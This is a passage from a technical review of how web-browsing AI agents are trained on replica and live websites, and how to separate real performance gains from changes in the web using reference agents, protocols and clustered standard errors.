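Copies can also become too easy. In 2025, the best model in REAL's main comparison solved 41% of the tasks, while people solved 96%. On WebHarbor's 306 test tasks, GPT-6 Astra now scores 86.7% when scripts check the results and 95.4% when an AI judge does. Scores this high leave little room to distinguish the strongest models, although smaller ones still score below 50%.

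### Do skills learned on copies work on live sites?

Kar and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter agent on replayed sites and another on generated sites, then tested both on live websites. The table shows their success rates in percent.

| Training sites | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | WebTailBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.6 | 24.1 | 21.8 |
| Replayed | 35.3 | 35.8 | 30.2 |
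| Generated | 39.2 | 34.2 | 33.5 |

Both agents improved on every benchmark. The second agent's scores are identical to those published for Weblica-8B, so it appears to be the same model. Mixing replayed and generated sites did not improve results further in early attempts.

If both agents' scores varied about as much as Weblica-8B's, the differences on Online-Mind2Web and WebTailBench are four to five times their standard errors. The difference on DeepShop is close to one standard error and could easily be due to chance. None of these standard errors includes variation between training runs.

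The agent trained on generated sites may have had an advantage on Online-Mind2Web, because Kar and colleagues chose the skills to practise by studying a larger model's attempts at that benchmark's tasks. This can't fully explain its lead, since it also led on WebTailBench. Replayed sites don't store changes or offer alternative routes, which could have held back the agent trained on them.

Not all of the improvement came from copies, because Weblica-8B was first trained to imitate 51,700 successful trajectories, apparently from live sites, before reinforcement learning. Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026) separate the two stages better in *MintAct*. They trained a family of agents for phones, desktops and websites, and used only Weblica's generated sites for reinforcement learning on the web.

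After imitation learning, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 57.5% on generated test sites and 30.0% on Online-Mind2Web. Reinforcement learning on generated sites alone raised these scores to 77.1% and 39.8%. The gain on live sites was half the gain on generated ones, so the agent transferred much, but not all, of what it learned. The final model, which combines all the domains, scored 39.1% on Online-Mind2Web.

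Gao and colleagues still had crashes and timeouts in their training environments. They exclude the affected trajectories from both the update and the group's average, so that valid attempts aren't compared with ones the environment disrupted.

*MintAct* also reports that training in artificial environments can lower a model's performance. After imitation training, the model scored 63.8% on AndroidWorld, a set of tasks in an Android phone emulator. Further training in synthetic phone and desktop environments lowered this to 59.8%, while training in the emulator and a real desktop system raised it to 66.7%. But the emulator was also the test environment, so its advantage may come from the model's familiarity with it as well as from its realism. On an iPhone benchmark, for which the model had no real training data, synthetic training raised the score from 12.8% to 22.3%.

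### Comparing copies with live training

Weblica-8B scored 39.2% on Online-Mind2Web, while OpenWebRL's smaller agent scored 67.0% after training on live sites. These scores don't show that live training is better, because the two projects started from different models and used different demonstrations for imitation. OpenWebRL's agent had already reached 47.0% before reinforcement learning, and its official tests used a commercial browser service.

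Comparisons that favour copies have similar problems. Kar and colleagues compared Weblica-8B with Fara-7B and MolmoWeb-8B, which scored 34.1% and 35.3% on the same benchmark. Those two agents learned by imitation, not reinforcement learning. They were also allowed at least 100 steps and several retries, while Weblica-8B was allowed 30 steps and no retries.

*WebHarbor* comes closer to a controlled test. Its agent and OpenWebRL's 4-billion-parameter agent start from the same model, go through the same imitation stage, and use the same learning method, browser software and type of reward. The main difference is that WebHarbor's agent practises on replicas. The table shows success rates in percent. Scripts check the results on the two self-hosted benchmarks.

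| Agent | WebVoyager (live) | Online-Mind2Web (live) | WebArena, 226 tasks | WebHarbor test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.2 | 47.0 | 26.1 | 29.1 |
| Trained on live sites | 74.1 | 67.0 | 20.4 | 19.7 |
| Trained on replicas | 81.2 | 70.4 | 28.8 | 30.0 |

The agent trained on replicas has the highest score in every column, but the live scores aren't directly comparable. Those in the first two rows were published by Yang and colleagues, whose official scores include blocked attempts. The WebHarbor team excluded invalid trials, such as those stopped by a CAPTCHA. The replica-trained agent's lead in the live columns would disappear if 9% of OpenWebRL's WebVoyager attempts and 5% of its Online-Mind2Web attempts had failed for reasons that would have led the WebHarbor team to exclude them. That is plausible, because in its own tests the team found 22% of WebVoyager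 tasks outdated and about 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks blocked.

The two self-hosted benchmarks avoid this problem, and the replica-trained agent's lead over the live-trained agent is statistically significant on both. However, most of that lead comes from the live-trained agent getting worse. Live training lowered the WebArena score from 26.1% to 20.4%, while training on replicas raised it from 26.1% to only 28.8%.

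A likely reason is the choice of tasks. WebHarbor's training includes logins, bookings and changes to accounts, which experimenters usually avoid on live sites. On WebHarbor's own test set, the agent improved most on tasks that involve logging in. The experiment therefore shows that replicas can provide useful practice that live sites can't safely offer. Because the tasks and websites changed at the same time, it can't establish whether removing environment noise also improved learning. It also covers only one model size.

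None of these studies isolated the effect of noise. That would require two agents to practise the same tasks with the same number of attempts, one on live sites and one on faithful copies, and then take the same live test. *Fara-1.5* reports that imitating trajectories from replicas of four websites, including GitHub and Allrecipes, improved a model's performance on the live versions. The comparison model had learned from other sites, so the gain may reflect familiarity with those four sites.

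### The argument for practising on the live web

The main objection to copies is that they leave out what makes the web difficult. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* notes that artificial environments often model delays and interface changes poorly. According to Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL*, an agent that practises in an overly simple environment learns only the "happy path" and fails when it encounters real-world noise.

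The same article still recommends controlled environments. A half-trained agent can delete data or make expensive purchases on the live web, and an overnight redesign can turn a correct trajectory into a misleading example. Amazon AGI Lab also warns that timeouts and unreliable resets make reinforcement learning less stable. It recommends realistic websites that run on dependable equipment.

Browser Use has chosen live sites rather than copies. Yue's *How we Made Scalable Long-Horizon RL Environments for Browser Use* describes how the company turns its users' requests into training tasks. It merges several hundred million submissions into about ten million distinct tasks and takes a sample, of which only about 13% is suitable. Nine models then make two attempts each at every task that passes further checks. Another agent studies the attempts, checks facts on the live site and writes a scoring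 guide with a date beside each fact.

Yue argues that copies remove what makes the live web hard, but the company also removes some of that difficulty by rejecting tasks that submit forms or make purchases, and tasks whose answers change faster than it can release new versions. Outdated content was the most common reason that tasks became impossible. The article describes one company's practice and doesn't test whether agents trained this way perform better than those trained on copies.

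### Adding faults on purpose

A copy doesn't have to be free of faults. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents NoisyAgent, a method that deliberately disturbs some training attempts. Its agents help simulated customers with orders, flights and phone service by calling software tools rather than using a browser. But a failed tool call resembles a server error, and a truncated result resembles a partly loaded page.

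Another language model creates the disturbances. It can make the customer vague or inconsistent, or make a tool return an error, an incomplete answer or false information. Training starts without disturbances. Once the agent's success rate with disturbances comes within five percentage points of its rate without them, the program makes the disturbances harsher and more frequent. It never disturbs more than half of the 64 attempts at a task.

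Chen and colleagues also calculate advantages separately for disturbed and undisturbed attempts. Suppose four undisturbed attempts all succeed and two of four disturbed attempts fail. In a single GRPO group, each failure would get an advantage of −1.73 and each success +0.58, so the undisturbed attempts would get credit partly for having met no fault. With separate groups, the undisturbed attempts get 0, the two disturbed successes get +1 and the two failures get −1, so the update depends on how the agent responded to the faults.

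A live website makes this harder, because the program often can't detect which attempts met a fault. Faults also seldom affect more than one attempt in a group. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of meeting a fault, only 6% of groups of eight contain two or more affected attempts. In the other groups with a fault, the program compares one affected attempt with seven normal ones, so a sensible response that still fails gets the same penalty as a careless one.

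After this training, an 8-billion-parameter model solved an average of 25.9% of tasks across six task types when faults were present, compared with 22.1% after ordinary training with GSPO, a close relative of GRPO. A 32-billion-parameter model solved 32.1%, compared with 27.5%. Without faults, the gains were smaller, from 28.6% to 29.9% for the smaller model and from 35.9% to 37.7% for the larger one.

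The way the faults entered training mattered a great deal. The table shows the smaller model's success rates on food-delivery tasks, in percent.

| Training | Test with faults | Test without faults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75 | 13.75 |
| No faults | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Faults in every attempt | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| Faults in some attempts, fixed difficulty | 20.00 | 21.50 |
| Faults in some attempts, rising difficulty | 21.50 | 22.25 |

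Disturbing every attempt removed most of the benefit of training, even on the test with faults. An agent that almost never succeeds has few good examples to learn from. The full method beat fault-free training by 5.5 points on the test with faults, about twice the standard error. The one-point difference on the fault-free test could be due to chance, but the full method scored higher without faults for all six task types and both model sizes.

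These results may not carry over fully to websites. AgentNoiseBench, the test with faults, uses the same two categories of disturbance as NoisyAgent, so agents trained with NoisyAgent had already practised on similar faults. The team behind the test also overlaps with Chen and colleagues. A browser agent would also face problems that don't occur in tool calls, such as a button that moves just before a click.

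### Which variation should an agent learn to handle?

A fault is worth including in training if users will encounter it and the agent's response can change the outcome. Temporary network errors meet both conditions. The refresh instruction that Kara and colleagues tested undid most of the damage on WebVoyager, so there was clearly a useful response for the agent to learn. A crash on an overloaded training machine meets neither condition, so penalising the agent for it only adds error to the update.

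Blocking is harder to classify. Users' agents do encounter CAPTCHAs, but probably less often than agents in a large training run. Instead of training at the higher rate, a developer could make a copied website show an access barrier in a small share of attempts, and reward the agent for reporting the barrier or using another permitted site.

Sometimes a live site changes in a legitimate way and the scoring is at fault, as when a price changes but the stored answer doesn't. An agent should be able to handle a new price, as a careful shopper can. Freezing the price on a copy of the site fixes the scoring, but the agent then no longer needs to check the price. A better copy would change the price between attempts and update the expected answer to match.

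How a test should handle noise also depends on what the experimenter wants to know. An experimenter comparing two agents can use a copy of a website to give both the same three-second delay at the same step. Predicting how often an agent will succeed for users requires knowing how common such delays are. REAL's settings can produce a delay or a failed booking, but experimenters still need to visit live websites to measure how often users encounter them.

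## How can a real change in performance be told from a change in the web?

Suppose a developer tests one agent on live sites in March and its successor in June, and the score rises from 60% to 66%. The new agent may be better, but the sites have also changed since March, and the developer may have edited the task list. To credit the six points to the agent, the developer needs an estimate of what the old agent would have scored in June.

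### How quickly tasks expire

About a year after Mind2Web was released, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *WebCanvas*, tried 780 of its tasks on the live sites. Although they had already left out every task that mentioned a date or time, 96 tasks (12%) no longer applied because the sites had changed. They also dropped 142 tasks that were ambiguous or hard to check, which left 542. Over three months, seven of those expired. Another 11 were still possible, but the recorded way of doing them had changed.

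Estimates of how many tasks have expired depend on whether they include tasks whose reference solutions are outdated but which an agent may still be able to do by another route. Xue and colleagues' figure of 47% includes them. Yuan and colleagues cite that figure as evidence that nearly half of Mind2Web went out of date within two years. If 12% of the remaining tasks became impossible each year, only 23% would be impossible after two years.

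At that rate, about 3% of tasks expire in three months. An unchanged agent that solves 66% of a fresh list would then score about two points lower. The drop would be about one point at the slower rate that Pan and colleagues saw in their 542 tasks, although seven expired tasks are too few for a precise estimate.

### Edited task lists

Developers who test on WebVoyager have dealt with expired tasks by editing the task list in different ways, as Akkil and colleagues document in detail.

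| System | Tasks used | Who checked the results | Reported success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's own agent | 643 | People and a model | 57 |
| Agent-E | 643 | People | 73.2 |
| Convergence | 640 | A model, then people | 82 |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | A model | 85.8 |
| Browser Use | 588 | A model; people reviewed failures | 89 |
| Project Mariner | Unknown | People | 83.5 |
| Operator | Unknown | Unknown | 87 |

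Browser Use's apparent lead of about three points over Skyvern may depend on which tasks each agent's developers removed. If each agent would have failed every task removed from its list, Browser Use would score 81.4% on the full list and Skyvern 84.7%. Browser Use's reviewers also checked only the attempts that the model had marked as failed or unclear, so their corrections could only raise the score.

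*Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) shows how much editing a task list can change an agent's score. The same agent solved 60.3% of all 643 WebVoyager tasks and 69.2% of an edited list of 536. The team had removed 48 tasks that earlier teams treated as impossible, 16 with outdated wording, and 43 on the Cambridge Dictionary site, which showed a bot check on nearly every visit. The judge had accepted the agent's answers on 17 of these 107 tasks, so either some of them were possible or the judge was wrong.

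An edited task list can still give a fair comparison if both agents use it and their results don't affect which tasks are changed or removed. Suppose two agents solve 60% and 66% of 300 tasks, and the evaluator then drops 60 tasks that neither solved. Their scores rise to 75% and 82.5%, and the gap grows from 6 points to 7.5. Pham-Dinh and colleagues avoided this by removing tasks only because of their website or wording.

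Their rule for blocked sites on Online-Mind2Web was less reliable. They removed a site if at least half of the agent's attempts there ended in a reported block over two full runs. Six of the nine sites they removed had only one task each, so one reported block in two visits was enough to remove them. A one-task site that blocks 30% of visits at random would be removed 51% of the time.

### The Emergence WebVoyager protocol

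Akkil and colleagues rewrote WebVoyager so that different teams, or one team at different times, would run the same test. Some of the original tasks had fixed dates, and evaluators had to choose new ones once those dates passed. Agent-E's developers moved the dates by eight months, Pham-Dinh and colleagues moved them by three years, and many other teams don't say what they did. The choice affects difficulty because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month. In the rewritten benchmark, Emergence WebVoyager, a script fills in the dates on the day of the test. A hotel stay in Bali, for example, always begins 20 days after the test and ends 24 days after it.

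Other changes remove different sources of variation. A search for locksmiths "open now" became a search for locksmiths open at 10:00 AM. Every task names a website, and an agent that finds the answer elsewhere fails. A model could answer about 15% of the original tasks from memory or with a simple search, so Akkil and colleagues replaced such tasks with harder ones.

Under the protocol, a person may step in only when a CAPTCHA appears on a site that the task requires. Evaluators may retry an attempt after an external fault, but not after an error by the agent or a bug in its software. They record a video of each attempt and how long it took, and two researchers review the attempt against written criteria.

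Akkil and colleagues recommend a US network address for every run. The location should stay the same because scores can differ between countries. Pan and colleagues' GPT-3.5 agent, using Chrome on Windows, completed 16.5% of tasks from the United States, 21.2% from Singapore and 8.7% from the United Kingdom. It also passed 40.2% of intermediate checks from the United States but only 23.6% from the United Kingdom.

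Operator scored lower under the new protocol, but the tasks and the rules changed together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Testing Operator on the old tasks under the new rules would have helped separate the two effects.

The protocol keeps the instructions consistent, but the websites can still change. A hotel stay 20 days ahead may fall in high season for one run and low season for another, and a redesign may change how an agent has to search for it.

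### What a redesign does to different agents

*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) measures the effect of redesigns using an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each built in six versions. Versions 1 to 5 follow web design from its early days to the present, and version 6 is mostly a clean, minimal design. The articles, products and 231 task goals stay the same, so the versions differ only in how the sites look and work. People solved 97.1% of the tasks on every version.

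The redesigns affected Qwen-3 VL 8B's score much more when it saw screenshots with numbered boxes than when it read the page's code. Across the same versions, its score ranged from 2.6% to 21.4% with screenshots and from 20.4% to 27.8% with code.

Ishmam and Marino also trained a text-only model, Qwen-3 4B, on different versions. The table shows its success rates in percent.

| Trained on | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Version 6 |
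|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No version | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Version 1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Version 5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

Training on version 1 barely raised the score on that version and halved it on version 5. Training on five versions raised the score on every version, including version 6, which was not used in training.

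*SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tests agents that learn reusable skills on one version of a site and then use them on another. Its 355 tasks run on self-hosted copies of GitLab, Magento (a shop system) and WordPress, with the same goals and scoring rules on both versions. In a harder condition, pop-ups also block the page until the agent closes them. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three models.

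| Method | Original version | Changed version | Loss in points | Changed version with pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALT | 46.8 | 41.2 | 5.7 | 19.1 |
| AWM | 50.1 | 41.3 | 8.8 | 16.9 |
| ASI | 53.7 | 41.8 | 11.8 | 15.8 |
| SkillWeaver | 35.1 | 17.8 | 17.3 | 9.7 |

ASI led WALT by almost seven points on the original sites and by less than one on the changed ones. An experimenter who tested ASI before the redesign and WALT afterwards would have seen a gap of 12.5 points.

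These redesigns are probably larger than most live sites go through in three months, so the losses don't predict what a typical agent would lose between March and June. But they show that one agent can lose three times as many points as another when a site changes.

### Running both agents side by side

The strongest design runs both agents on each task, one right after the other and in either order, before moving on to the next task. A site that slows down for an afternoon or changes its layout then affects both agents. If the change affects one agent more, that difference is part of how the agents compare on the current web.

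The two agents should take turns going first, because the first visit to a site can affect the second. Suppose agents A and B would each solve 60% of tasks if they were never blocked, and a site blocks 2% of first visits but 8% of second visits from the same address. If B always went second, A would score 58.8% and B 55.2%. Alternating the order gives both agents the same average block rate.

Spacing out visits also helps. On Online-Mind2Web, Pham-Dinh and colleagues ran at most one attempt on a site at a time and waited two minutes between attempts, because bot checks had become more common as requests increased. On the sites they kept, only 5 of 560 attempts ended with the agent reporting a block. Spacing out visits takes longer on benchmarks with few sites. WebVoyager has about 43 tasks per site, so testing two agents on one site would take about ten hours if each attempt took five minutes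 and was followed by a two-minute wait.

Alternating between agents can still hide a fault in one of them. If agent A clicks so fast that a site blocks the shared network address, agent B will be blocked too. Giving each agent its own address prevents this, but one address may have a better reputation with websites than the other. The experimenter can balance that difference by swapping the addresses halfway through.

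An experimenter can check the whole set-up by running an agent against itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. For a browser agent, the experimenter would run A under two labels, with the same rules about order and timing as in the real comparison. A difference much larger than random variation would mean that the set-up favours one label.

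### A frozen reference agent

Sometimes the developer no longer has agent A, or has only its published score. A third agent that stays exactly the same can then show how the test has changed. Suppose this reference agent, R, scored 50% in March and 54% in June. The adjusted gain from A to B is

(B in June − A in March) − (R in June − R in March) = (66 − 60) − (54 − 50) = 2 points

The calculation uses four scores, each with its own random error. If the errors are independent and each run has a standard deviation of 1.9 points, the value calculated earlier for Weblica-8B on 300 tasks, the standard error of the adjusted gain is √(4 × 1.9²) = 3.8 points. The 95% interval runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 9, which is too wide to tell whether B is better than A.

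Without the reference agent, the developer would report a gain of 6 points with a standard error of 2.7, which looks like clear evidence of progress. That standard error accounts for random variation between runs but not for changes in the web. The reference agent's 4-point rise also has a standard error of 2.7, so the web may not have become easier.

If A is still available, the developer can run it alongside B in June. The table compares the standard errors in points.

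| Design | One run of each | Four runs of each |
|---|---|---|
| A in March, B in June, R at both dates | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| A and B together in June | 2.7 | 1.3 |

The developer would need about 15 runs each of A and B, side by side, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of 2 points. With the reference design, the developer would need about 29 runs each of A and B, plus 29 runs of R at each date.

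Extra runs in June can't make up for too few runs in March. If the developer runs A and R only once each in March, the standard error stays above 2.7 points no matter how often they run B and R in June. A developer who expects to make later comparisons should therefore run the reference agent several times at the start.

Keeping the reference agent the same means saving its model, instructions, browser software and step limit. An open-weight model is safer for this than one available only through a company's service, because the company can update or withdraw it. The judge has to stay the same too. Pham-Dinh and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge WebVoyager attempts because the model in the official script was no longer available. If the judge has to change, the developer can rescore the saved trajectories from March with the new one.

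### When the adjustment fails

Subtracting 4 points assumes that the changes in the web would have raised agent A's score by as many points as they raised the reference agent's. But if fewer blocks caused the rise, every agent's score should grow by the same factor. The reference agent's score grew by 8%, so A's would have grown from 60% to 64.8%, and B's gain would be 1.2 points. If the sites instead became easier in a way that removed the same share of every agent's failures, A would have reached 63.2%, and B's gain would be 2.8 points. The choice of assumption matters little here because these estimates differ by less than the standard error of 3.8 points.

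The error is much larger when a redesign affects the agents differently. In Ishmam and Marino's results, the untrained Qwen-3 4B scored 3.2 points lower on version 5 than on version 1, while the model trained on version 1 scored 13.3 points lower. An experimenter using the untrained model as the reference would conclude that the trained agent had become 10.1 points worse, although only the websites had changed.

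Pan and colleagues found signs of the same problem on live sites. MindAct, a model trained on saved Mind2Web pages, solved 10% of 40 tasks on those pages, and GPT-4 solved 5%. On the live sites a year later, MindAct solved 7.5% and GPT-4 solved 10%. This is only weak evidence that the changed sites hurt MindAct more, because the two tests used different scoring rules and a single task is worth 2.5 percentage points.

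A good reference agent should resemble the agents it helps to compare. It should view pages in the same way, whether as text or screenshots, and have a similar success rate, because an agent that solves almost nothing can't show that the test has become harder. The reference agent should also use the same network and work at a similar pace, because websites may block agents based on their behaviour.

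Running two or three different reference agents partly tests the assumption. If a text-based agent gains four points between March and June and a screenshot-based agent loses two, no single correction will suit every agent. The developer can then report the result under both corrections, or rerun A if possible.

### Checking tasks before the test

A solvability check removes expired tasks before any agent attempts them. When the recorded solution to a PersonaTrail task no longer replays, Yang, Ki and colleagues use a language model to look for another way to complete it, and they exclude the task only if that fails. This keeps tasks that are still possible after a site change such as a moved menu.

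Pan and colleagues designed their checks to keep working after small website redesigns. They mark the steps that every solution must include, such as applying a genre filter on a film site, and where possible they identify these steps by the page's address instead of a particular button. They then use scheduled replays to find tasks that have stopped working. Repairing a task took about half as much human work as creating it.

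The check has to apply to the earlier score as well. Suppose 30 of the 300 tasks expired between March and June, and A had solved 12 of them. A's March score on the remaining 270 tasks is 168/270, or 62.2%, and B's score on the same 270 should be compared with that figure. Akkil and colleagues recommend a similar correction for leaderboards, in which maintainers remove tasks that become impossible and update all earlier scores. This requires developers to publish their results for each task.

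Solvability checks can't correct for a change in difficulty. A task that once took five clicks may now take twelve and still pass the check. The check also shows only whether the task was solvable at the time of the replay, so an outage an hour later can still affect the test. Yang and colleagues warn that site changes may especially affect comparisons with previously published WebVoyager scores, because WebVoyager is older than the other live benchmarks they use.

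### Comparing results task by task

Repeated runs and careful analysis reduce or measure random error, but they can't remove the effect of websites changing between March and June. They work best when the agents run at the same time.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends subtracting one model's result from the other's on each question and then averaging the differences. This removes the variation caused by differences in question difficulty. In the March and June example, treating the two sets of 300 results as independent samples of tasks gives a standard error of 3.9 points for the difference. The standard error falls to 2.7 points if the task list is fixed, because only the variation between attempts then matters.

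Miller also recommends sampling several answers to each question, but advises against changing the temperature just to reduce variance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) combines repeated answers with task-by-task comparison. In its example with 164 questions, this lowers the standard error from about 4 points to between 1 and 2. The paper also shows that one error bar per model is not generally enough for comparing models, because the uncertainty depends on which two are compared.

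Repeated attempts at one task don't count as extra tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example with five tasks and three attempts at each. It averages the three attempts at each task, leaving five differences to analyse. The test statistic is 2.41, below the 2.78 needed for significance with so few tasks. An analyst who treated the 15 results as separate would have used a threshold of about 2.14 and declared a difference.

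Pham-Dinh and colleagues used an exact McNemar test, which considers only the tasks that one agent solved and the other failed. On WebVoyager, a specially trained version of their agent scored 65.5% and the untrained version scored 59.9% (p = 0.023). Given the net gain of 30 tasks, that p-value implies that the two versions had different results on about 165 of the 536 tasks. Each version ran only once, and the test assumes that tasks are independent, so it accounts for scattered failures but not for an outage that affects many attempts in one run.

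Tasks on the same website are seldom independent. If Booking changes its date picker, dozens of hotel tasks may become harder for one agent at the same time. A clustered standard error allows for this by adding up the differences within each site before squaring them:

SE = √(Σ S_g²) / n

Here n is the number of tasks, and S_g is the sum of each task's difference minus the average difference, taken over all tasks on website g. If each site has k tasks and the correlation between their differences is ρ, clustering multiplies the standard error by about √(1 + (k − 1)ρ). If ρ were 0.05, for example, this factor would be 1.76 for WebVoyager, which has 43 tasks per site, and 1.03 for Online-Mind2Web, which has about two.

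Ignoring such groups can make results look far too certain. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, cites cases in which clustered standard errors were more than three times the usual ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. By that finding, a reported standard error of 1.3 points should be between 2.2 and 3.3.

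Standard errors clustered by website are unreliable when a benchmark covers only a few websites, and WebVoyager covers 15. A developer who wants to know how agents compare across the web will learn more from adding websites than from adding tasks on the same ones.

### Checkpoints during training

During reinforcement learning, a developer compares successive checkpoints (saved copies of the model). If the reward falls, the model may have become worse or the websites may be blocking more attempts. The average reward also depends on which tasks the program selected, so the developer needs a fixed list of test tasks to tell these causes apart.

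The model from before reinforcement learning can serve as the frozen reference. At regular intervals, the developer runs it and the latest checkpoint side by side on the test list. Suppose the latest checkpoint solves 45% of tasks on accessible sites and the original model solves 30%. The table shows their scores in percent if the share of blocked attempts rises from 2% to 12%, the range plotted in the WebGym study.

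| Blocked attempts | Latest checkpoint | Original model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 44.1 | 29.4 | 14.7 | 1.5 |
| 12% | 39.6 | 26.4 | 13.2 | 1.5 |

The checkpoint's score falls by 4.5 points although the model hasn't become worse. The difference between the two scores also shrinks, which could look like a slight loss of skill. Their ratio stays the same because blocking reduces both scores by the same factor.

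A developer can detect only large changes with a small test list. If attempts vary as much as Weblica-8B's do, the score from one run on 100 tasks has a standard deviation of 3.3 points, and the difference between two agents' scores has a standard error of 4.7 points. Averaging four consecutive checks halves that error, but the developer then takes longer to notice a problem.

If the original model's score drops only on websites that the training program also visits, the program's own traffic is a likely cause. The developer can test this by running a few attempts from another network address. The developer can also run the latest checkpoint on self-hosted copies of the sites. A drop there can't come from changes in the live web, so it points to the model. But a drop only on live sites may still come from the model, if it has lost a skill that the copies don't require.

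Choosing the best of many checkpoints can also make performance appear to improve when it hasn't. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has a standard deviation of 1.9 points, the highest score will be about 2.9 points above their true level on average. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against selecting the best run after seeing the results. The developer can still choose a checkpoint this way, but should then test it again and report only the new score.
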